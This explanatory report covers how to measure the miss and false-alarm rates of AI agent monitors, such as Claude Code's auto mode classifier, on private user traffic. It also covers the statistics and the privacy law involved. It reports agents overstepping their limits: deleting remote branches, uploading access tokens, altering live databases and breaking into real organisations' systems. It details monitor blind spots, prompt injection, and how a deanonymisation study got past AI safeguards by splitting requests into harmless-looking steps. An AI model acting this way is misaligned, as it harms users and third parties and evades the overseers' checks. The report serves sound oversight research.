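# Testing AI agent monitors on private user traffic without exposing users

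## What agent monitors do and whose data they read

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools. It can run commands on a computer, send email, edit files or query a database, sometimes for hours without anyone watching each step. Agents occasionally do things their users didn't want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a log of such incidents among its own staff, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a few of them. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

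A monitor is an automated check, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Some monitors step in before an action runs. Others work offline, reviewing the records afterwards and passing suspicious ones to people. Both kinds read the transcript of an agent session, which consists of the user's messages, the agent's own text, its tool calls (the commands and other requests it issued) and whatever the tools returned.

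The provider, which runs the AI model, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own work or product, may each hold transcripts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Anthropic's coding agent to all 550 of its employees. In that case, Anthropic was the provider and Garner was the deployer.

Monitors sometimes block harmless actions and sometimes let harmful ones through. Counting these errors requires either real transcripts, which are private, or a good substitute for them.

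### One monitor, step by step

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks users for approval before most commands and file edits, and they tire of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, which suggests that many click without reading. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes these approval decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

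An agent's proposed action passes through the following steps, somewhat simplified:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules and a fixed allowlist of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Allowed actions run at once. Very broad permissions, such as a rule that lets any shell command run, lapse while auto mode is on, because they would keep the riskiest commands away from the classifier.
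2. Edits to most files inside the project folder also run unchecked, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and nearly everything else go to a fast filter. Here the classifier gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. This slower check clears most of the false alarms, at the price of letting a few more dangerous actions through.
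5. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads only part of the transcript. In the original design, it received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while Claude Code removed the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic excluded the prose because an agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It excluded tool results because they can contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Including the prose and tool results made the classifier perform worse on a test set of overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls caught more harm, but the classifier then blocked actions that users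 had clearly requested.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented, because the thinned input lacks that information.

A separate probe complicates testing because it scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them, so auto mode as a whole reads far more than the classifier does. The design also keeps changing. In Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also receives the project's instruction file, its default model has changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers review the actions, replacing separate requests from the user's machine. Anthropic describes what it strips out only for those separate requests. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the version and setup tested.

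### What a transcript can contain

The classifier may need only part of a transcript, but a researcher checking its verdict will often need the rest. For example, whether a deletion was harmful can depend on what the deleted folder held, which is recorded in the tool results.

Source code is the most obvious private material in a coding session. Passwords and access tokens also appear, and one of auto mode's default rules blocks commands that would print a live credential into the transcript. Users may also bring in personal matters, such as a folder of medical bills to sort or a letter to a landlord's solicitor to redraft. The record then includes their health or legal problem along with the file names and the account.

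Much of the material concerns people who never used the product. An agent that works through an inbox copies in emails from people who don't know that an AI company's systems now hold their words. Garner has connected Claude Code to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, which companies use for customer records, support requests and bulk data, so a single query could bring customers' details into a session. Vorwerck reports that unattended agents at the software company Gusto compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira, where colleagues write to one another.

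Anthropic's rules for the classifier treat session transcripts as sensitive, along with login keys, browser profiles and exports of user data. An agent in auto mode may not add them even to a private repository unless the user has named both the source and the destination.

Agent transcripts are harder to anonymise than tables of records. In a table of hospital visits, names and birth dates sit in separate columns, so a data manager can delete the names, round off the dates and count how many rows still look alike. A transcript has no columns, and the same woman may appear as a name in a message, a username in a file path, an email address in the history of a code repository and "my sister, who runs the bakery by the station". Software finds email addresses easily because they have a fixed form, but it has much more trouble with descriptions like the bakery one. Small facts also accumulate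 over a long session until together they point to one person, even though none of them would alone. Deleting the names yields de-identified data, in which people may still be recognisable, rather than anonymous data, from which no person can reasonably be identified. With source code, the secret is the code itself, so deleting names does not protect it.

Redaction can also spoil the test. Auto mode decides whether an upload is dangerous partly by checking whether the destination belongs to the user's organisation, and Anthropic tells customers to list their trusted repositories, storage and domains for that purpose. Redacting those names removes information the classifier had in real use. Replacing them with consistent false names would do less damage, but a study would have to measure how much less.

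### How companies test monitors now

Companies mostly rely on two kinds of test. One uses synthetic attacks, where testers write transcripts of an agent doing something harmful and count how many the monitor catches. For its first evaluation of auto mode, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to smuggle data out. Later, the AI safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in real coding sessions over a two-week pilot and withheld one set so that Anthropic could not tune the classifier to it.

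A tester who invents attacks knows the right answer and can make as many cases as the budget allows, but the result depends on which attacks the tester thought of. Anthropic described Apollo's attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warned that the miss rate on them "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". The real rate could be lower, because nobody has disguised the harms, or higher, because real requests can be ambiguous. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite a branch's history, and that sort of ambiguity is hard to invent convincingly.

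The other test uses staff traffic. Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 harmful actions from staff sessions. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on the tool calls, and the miss rate was 17% on the harmful actions. OpenAI similarly monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, IT Brief UK reported.

Staff traffic is real, but employees of an AI company are unusual users. They know what agents get wrong, and much of their work runs on infrastructure that the company controls. The public includes beginners, accountants, people who write in other languages, and people who intend harm. New kinds of use also bring new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed, and that the company then paused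 access. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only when people use a model in the full range of real situations. Public use will therefore presumably expose failures that staff use does not.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in customers' sessions. It used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data, so the comparison excluded any harmful sessions that the systems had missed. Gusto, which deploys auto mode, found at least one auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, but this figure does not measure how many of those denials were correct.

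### What outsiders can learn from company reports

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a review from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Jørgensen and Homewood examined the published evidence on offline monitoring of agents that AI companies use for their own work. As far as they knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything on the subject. They concluded that outsiders could not judge from this evidence how well either company's monitoring works overall.

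Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get past the later filters and reach a human reviewer. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. An attack can therefore count as caught in the published figure without a person ever seeing it. OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

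GovAI asks companies to publish four figures: the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. If they don't, the second and third figures are of little use.

The request for a breakdown by deployment looks well judged. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. Yet its monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues favour embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's.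 In the first of these, in March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that it missed all calls made by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). That traffic came from staff, though, and it is harder to ask a company to open its customers' sessions to an outsider.

Beyond these two companies, Tech Policy Press mentions a Google DeepMind roadmap for monitoring its internal agents. For released products, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) surveyed developers' published safety frameworks and found that about half included a dedicated process for investigating incidents. Such plans and procedures do not include error rates.

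### What a study must protect, and the routes to the data

An outside test on private traffic puts three groups at risk, and a safeguard for one may do nothing for the others.

Some of the users who wrote the messages have agreed to let the provider use their data for training or analysis, but that does not mean they have agreed to let a visiting researcher read about their illness. Other people mentioned in the transcripts have not agreed to any use of their data, and asking them is impractical because no list of them exists. Removing the account holder's name from a session does not protect these people, such as a patient whose email is in it.

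A deployer risks exposing its code, prices and customer lists, and the provider risks revealing which attacks its monitor misses. An employee's consent to research does not cover the employer's secrets, and code can still be worth stealing even with every personal name removed.

Researchers have several possible routes to a measurement:

- They can use traffic that people have published or agreed to share, or replay recorded tasks, although public chat logs show little of what agents do.
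- Information-sharing bodies, through which firms exchange reports of threats and incidents, could pool cases that monitors missed.
- A company-run query system lets researchers put questions to the conversations a company holds and returns only summary answers.
- A trusted research environment is a secure computing facility where approved researchers analyse sensitive data and from which only checked results may leave.
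- Federated evaluation sends the monitor to the places that hold the data, runs it there and collects only the scores.
- Differential privacy, which can be combined with any of the others, adds random noise to published results so that they can depend only to a limited degree on any one person's data.

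## Deciding what to measure and how much traffic it takes

A study needs a written definition of harm before it collects any data. For example, auto mode blocks an agent from deleting remote branches when the user has only asked it to "clean up old branches", because the user may have meant the local copies, but some users do mean the remote ones. Without a rule for such cases, reviewers will label them differently, and their disagreement will affect every rate the study reports.

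The study also needs a unit to count, either sessions or single actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On one of the paper's benchmarks, a session counts as caught if the monitor would reject any action in it, so a monitor can let several harmful actions through and still score well. Counting single actions is stricter and matches the decision that auto mode makes.

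Five measurements cover most of what an outsider would want to know.

| Measurement | Meaning | Data and labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor flags | Counts of all actions and all flags, plus labels on a sample of flagged actions |
| Miss rate on known harms | Share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through, among harms that somebody has already found | Confirmed harmful actions, with enough of each transcript to run the monitor again |
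| Miss rate on all harms | The same share, including harms that nobody noticed | Labels on unflagged actions as well as flagged ones |
| Coverage | Share of traffic that the monitor reads | Counts only, but from a log that does not depend on the monitor |
| Variation | Differences in these rates across users, products and time | All of the above for each group, with enough harmful actions in each |

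### A month of 10 million actions

In a hypothetical month, agents perform 10 million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor checks every action, with the 0.4% false-alarm rate and 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 830 | 39,996 | 40,826 |
| Not flagged | 170 | 9,959,004 | 9,959,174 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

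Precision, the share of flagged actions that are in fact harmful, is 830 divided by 40,826, or about 2%. It is this low mostly because the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is low. With the same two error rates, precision would be 17% if 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful and 0.2% if 1 in 100,000 were. A precision figure from one kind of traffic is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

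Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. This monitor is right on 99.6% of the actions, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, raise the same problem with an EU law that requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. They built a crude keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

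Measuring the false-alarm rate takes little labeling. If reviewers label 1,000 flagged actions chosen at random, they should find about 20 harmful ones. Combined with the total counts, that result puts the month's false-alarm rate at 0.40%, to within 0.01 percentage points.

Measuring misses takes far more human review. The 170 missed harms are spread among about 9.96 million unflagged actions, or about one in every 58,600. People reviewing actions at random would have to read roughly 586,000 to find ten misses. At a minute each, that is about five years of one person's working time, and ten misses would still only place the miss rate between 9% and 27%.

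A smaller review can mislead badly. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged actions would find no harm 84% of the time. Yet finding none is compatible with the monitor missing almost 3,000 harmful actions in the month, more than three quarters of the total.

### What the March 2026 tests settle

The three sets of actions on which Anthropic tested auto mode differ greatly in how much they can support.

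The 0.4% false-alarm rate on staff traffic is about 40 calls in 10,000, with a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100.) The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because calls from the same session resemble each other, but the figure still describes staff traffic well enough for most purposes.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 harmful actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In the hypothetical month, that range corresponds to between 94 and 297 missed harms. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 217 harmful actions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a study would have to find every harmful action among 2.2 million actions to get that many.

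Anthropic identified the 52 harms because either an employee refused the action when the agent proposed it or somebody flagged it afterwards. The 17% is therefore a miss rate on harms that a person or a system had noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter and to decide which parts of the transcript the classifier should read, and results on cases that guided the design tend to look better than results on new cases.

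The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 but flagged 8.5% of the staff traffic. In the hypothetical month, it would avoid roughly 100 misses but raise some 850,000 false alarms, which explains why Anthropic added the slower check.

Auto mode missed 5.7% of the 1,000 synthetic leaks. The large sample makes the interval narrow, from 4.4% to 7.3%, and it does not overlap with the interval for the 52 real actions. Although many of the synthetic leaks were disguised, auto mode caught them more often than it caught honest overreach by a helpful agent.

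Trębacz and colleagues divide the work in the same way. They measured approvals on OpenAI's internal traffic but tested for misses on synthetic cases, because the internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases. Their monitor caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. They give no case counts, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

### What the August 2026 follow-up adds

Anthropic later compared auto mode with human approval, using 1,053 paid professional testers in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

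The comparison is strong because both sides judged identical commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers also got worse with practice, refusing about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, none of their own files were at stake, which may have made them careless. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the real misses mostly depended on whether the user had given permission, so auto mode's 11% miss rate applies to easy cases.

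The same announcement included two outside tests. Auto mode's miss rate on Apollo Research's planted attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In the withheld set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which is decent evidence of an improvement.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Repeats of one scenario are not independent, so zero successes in 72 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of about 4%. Even with permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, so the test can hardly show what the monitor contributed.

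### Why flagged sessions cannot reveal unnoticed harm

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged customer sessions, a model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

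Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. If each mode produced 630 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 10,000 manual sessions and 26,250 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each group, so outsiders cannot rule this out. Users also chose auto mode for themselves at that time, and they may have chosen it for different work. The result is consistent with the experiment on paid testers, which supports the direction of the difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

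Labelling flagged sessions cannot reveal the monitor's miss rate on all harms, however many sessions are sampled. If reviewers in the invented month labelled all 40,826 flagged actions, they would find 830 harms but none of the 170 that the monitor missed. User complaints help only a little. If users reported 30 of the misses, the apparent miss rate would be 3.5%, well below the true rate of 17%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because it arises when only patients who test positive have their diagnosis checked.

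Complaints may not even track the total. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Across types of violation, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Agent misbehaviour seems likely to be even harder to notice, since many users never look at the individual commands the agent runs.

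### Coverage and variation

Measuring coverage requires no labels, but the count of all actions has to come from a log that keeps running even when the monitor isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows why, although it concerns content filters rather than an agent monitor. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, which came to about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also stopped flagged exchanges from being recorded, so the filters' own records would have shown no sign of the gap.

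Researchers also have to specify which actions to include in a rate's denominator. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area with no network access by default. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and rejected 7, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions.

Low coverage does no harm if the unread actions are safe, as most sandboxed ones presumably are. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on a workload where the unread actions were not safe. Its 128 requests were deliberately vague about which branches, jobs, services or stored files the user meant, and the team decided in advance which targets the agent could touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the harmful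 ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check. It checked 91 of the 142 harmful actions and blocked 27. It missed 70% of the harmful actions it checked, and 81% of all harmful actions, counting the edits it did not check.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, which seems right. Their requests put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and some of the file edits happened because the usual command-line tool was missing from the test environment. But a monitor's miss rate evidently varies with the work. Within this benchmark, it ranged from 53% for cancelling jobs to 93% for deleting stored files. False alarms rose from 9% to 35% when the same requests concerned a high-stakes environment.

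Measuring such differences in real traffic multiplies the data a study needs. If the 1,000 harmful actions in the hypothetical month came equally from twenty products, each product would have 50, about as many as in Anthropic's test set. Even if every harmful action were found and labelled, the uncertainty range for each product's miss rate could be as wide as 9% to 30%, and any noise added for privacy would widen it. False-alarm rates are much easier to measure by product because every product has plenty of harmless actions. A study with a limited budget should probably choose two or three large groups in advance and measure only those.

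### Looking for misses without reading everything

Reviewers can focus on unflagged actions that look suspicious, and the study can then correct for the uneven sampling. A separate model gives each action a risk score, and the study samples high-scoring actions more often. It then weights each harm found by the inverse of the action's chance of selection, so a harmful action with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten. Every action must have some chance of selection, however low its score.

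Dobi and colleagues report that this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label at Pinterest as sampling by views alone. In a simulation on toxic comments, Wei and colleagues sorted comments into bands by score and sampled within each band, which cut labelling by up to half. Reweighting keeps such estimates correct on average even if the score is poor.

When harms are very rare, an estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single study. Suppose the score places 1% of the unflagged actions in a suspicious band, and that band holds half of the 170 misses. Reading 10,000 actions from the band should turn up eight or nine misses. Reading 10,000 from the remaining 9.86 million would turn up none 92% of the time, and a single miss found there would count as almost 1,000 in the estimate. Most studies of this design would therefore report about half the true number,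 and a few would report several times the true number.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) found in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* that combining bands with score-based sampling usually beat either method alone. The gain can disappear when the scores are a poor match for the real errors. The rarest errors in their experiments made up 0.44% of cases, roughly 250 times the share of misses among unflagged actions in the invented month, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain at the invented month's much lower rate.

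Planting harmful actions in real traffic removes the need to search for them, because researchers already know which actions are harmful. About 217 planted cases would be enough to measure a 17% miss rate to within five percentage points, and researchers could also check whether each case reached a human reviewer. One safe way to plant a case, used in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, is to change what the reviewer sees without changing the agent's real command. However, the miss rate for planted cases may not apply to real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of invented leaks and 17% of real overeager actions, so a study that planted only invented leaks would have reported about a third of the miss rate for real overeager actions. Modeling the planted cases on real misses, including their vague requests and partial permissions, would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

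A second monitor makes it possible to estimate auto mode's miss rate with the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They mark one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the second monitor catches 700 of the 1,000 harms, and auto mode also caught 581 of those 700. Auto mode then caught 83% of the harms the second monitor found, which gives the correct miss rate of 17%.

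The calculation works only if the two monitors fail independently. If both tend to catch the same cases, they might have 660 catches in common, and the estimated miss rate would drop to 6%. Two AI models with similar training probably miss some of the same cases. Still, when Anthropic replayed three serious cybersecurity incidents through its monitors, auto mode and an offline monitor failed on different ones. A second monitor that reads different parts of the transcript is likely to be more useful than another copy of the same design.

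### AI judges and the people who check them

An AI judge, a model that labels actions in place of a human reviewer, could read all 9.96 million unflagged actions, but its own false alarms would then be the main problem. Dobi and colleagues describe a case where 0.1% of items break the rules and the judge wrongly labels 0.1% of the acceptable ones as violations. About half of the violations it reports are mistakes. In the invented month, the same judge would produce nearly 10,000 false positives and find at most 170 violations that the monitor missed.

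A standard correction for the judge's errors gives the true share of harmful items as (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), where *p* is the share of all items the judge labels harmful, *r* is the share of harmful items it correctly labels harmful, and *f* is the share of harmless items it wrongly labels harmful. The study estimates *r* and *f* from items that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both these estimates and the main sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one set of estimates for different models without justification, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. The same caution would apply when comparing two agents or two products.

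For very rare harms, the correction fails in practice. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless actions and find that the judge wrongly labeled 10 of them harmful. The 95% interval for *f* is then 0.05% to 0.18%, or 5,400 to 18,300 false positives across the month. That range is too wide to estimate 170 misses by subtraction. It is better to use the judge as a filter and have people read everything it labels harmful, which is roughly 10,000 actions, compared with 586,000 for random review. The study must then separately estimate how many real misses the judge overlooks, which again requires planted cases or a random sample.

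Human labels also contain errors. In Ji and colleagues' study, a person checked 50 of the AI judge's verdicts and agreed with 44, so the true agreement rate could be anywhere between 76% and 94%. The team also judged that some of the disagreements had no clear right answer.

People also miss rare things more often. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images. Taking a majority vote slightly raised the miss rate, because when the typical reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

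Engineers reading commands may perform differently from students looking at cells, but harmful agent actions are far rarer than one in ten, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse than the students. In a field experiment with medical images, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by making half of the practice items positive, so that reviewers stayed used to seeing positives, and by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A study of agent monitors could easily do both.

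### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's 2026 search for a handful of incidents gives some idea of the effort involved. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models should have had no internet access. The review found six runs where a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this group in August while preparing material for METR and found a seventh such run in it, from January.

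Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from sources including its internal red team, evaluations, training environments, and subagent logs. These were records of testing and training rather than a sample of customer traffic, so the search raised fewer privacy problems than an outside study would face.

A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending just one minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of working time. The search found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

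Finding all four incidents again is a useful check, but a search that catches only about half of such incidents could also have found all four, and Anthropic already knew what these looked like. The first scan also looked only for traces of internet access, so a harmful action that left none, such as deleting a shared folder on an internal network, would have stayed among the 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed.

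## What the law permits

Privacy law limits tests on customers' sessions, and the limits depend on where the users live, whose account the agent ran under and who wants to view the sessions. The strictest general law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person and applies even to companies outside Europe if they offer services to people there. The UK kept a close copy after leaving the EU. The US has no general federal privacy law and relies on separate statutes for particular kinds of data, such as stored messages and health records.

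The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. An AI company is usually the controller for consumer accounts and a processor for business ones.

### When a transcript stops being personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a provider that could make its transcripts anonymous could share them with anyone without breaching data protection law. Removing names is not enough to make data anonymous. Many studies replace each name with a code and keep the key separately, which is called pseudonymisation. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether pseudonymised data were still personal for a recipient who never gets the key.

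The EU's highest court addressed this in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they were due compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several respondents complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

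According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding effectively prevents the recipient from identifying anyone, the data may fall outside data protection law in that recipient's hands. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the controller could identify when it collected them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) knew who its commenters were, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

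A provider might replace the account names in user sessions with codes and give the sessions to a university. If the researchers cannot identify anyone, data protection law may not apply to their copy. It still applies to the provider, which should have told users at the outset that outside researchers might receive their data. If the privacy notice didn't say so, redacting the transcripts later will not fix that.

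The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, has tried to turn the ruling into a procedure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) is a draft, adopted in July. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation, so the final wording may differ. The draft contains three criteria:

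- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person. An agent session of any length is almost certain to fail, since no two people issue the same requests about the same files.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match the data to another dataset about the same person, as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises it. Code in a transcript may match code in a public repository that carries its author's name.
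- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person that general knowledge would not have supplied. A session about medical bills invites such conclusions.

The EDPB considers data that pass all three safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but only if further analysis shows that nobody with access is reasonably likely to single a person out. Transcripts will nearly always need this analysis, and several positions in the draft make it hard for them to pass. If even one person is identifiable, the whole dataset falls under the GDPR unless the holder separates out the personal part. A contract in which researchers promise not to identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. The holder also has to consider leaks, rogue employees and anyone the recipient might pass the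 data to. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so earlier assessments may no longer hold.

Whether data counts as personal also depends on the researcher's role. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the agency works on the retailer's behalf and the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for both. If an independent institute receives hospital records and chooses its own methods, regulators would judge identifiability by what the institute itself could do. By the same reasoning, a firm that a provider hires to test its monitor handles personal data even if every name has been removed, while an independent university might not. But if anyone in the transcripts proves identifiable, the university has a controller's duties of its own.

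Error rates and counts are much easier to anonymize than transcripts, but they aren't automatically anonymous. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that a team containing five of them earns €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Researchers testing a monitor could make the same mistake by publishing the number of flags for all users and then for all but one.

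The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone in the data. This intruder is reasonably competent but starts with no prior knowledge, has no specialist skills such as hacking, and does not commit crimes. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The test suits a study on a small budget because one person can spend a few days trying to identify people in a sample before the provider releases the rest. The EDPB draft is more demanding in one respect, since its list of people who might obtain the data includes cybercriminals. Under both approaches, the hope that nobody will try to identify people counts for little.

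### Six scientists in a public dataset

Anthropic unintentionally provided a good test case in December 2025, when it published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer and with some details redacted. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, who had each described a recent project from first idea to final result.

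Li used one AI model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. For each of these, a second model with web search looked for matching publications, ranked them and rated its confidence in each. Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches at the highest confidence level. Seven interviews had such a match. Li compared them with the publications by hand and accepted six. Some of the works were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary consumer AI services, and avoided their safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps.

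Six is a quarter of the interviews that mentioned publications and about 5% of all the scientists. Neither rate applies directly to agent transcripts. Scientists describing published papers are unusually easy to find on the web, and someone fixing a private payroll script would leave less to search for, but a coding session is full of usernames, file paths and repository names that nobody would mention in an interview. Models have also improved since Li's study. The exact rate hardly matters legally, because a search that costs 50 cents is plainly a means "reasonably likely to be used", and under the EDPB's draft a single success would make an undivided dataset personal data.

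Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the dataset and asking participants again for consent. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It amended the dataset's description but had taken no other action by 8 January 2026. Consent is a legitimate justification for publishing, and a better one than redaction, but it would not work for most agent traffic because that traffic includes other people's messages.

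### Reusing consumer transcripts

If the transcripts are personal data, a provider that wants to reuse them needs a purpose compatible with the original one and a legal basis for the new use. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft from April, confirms that regulators presume research to be compatible with the controller's original purpose. The controller can often keep the same legal basis, but it must check that it suits the research.

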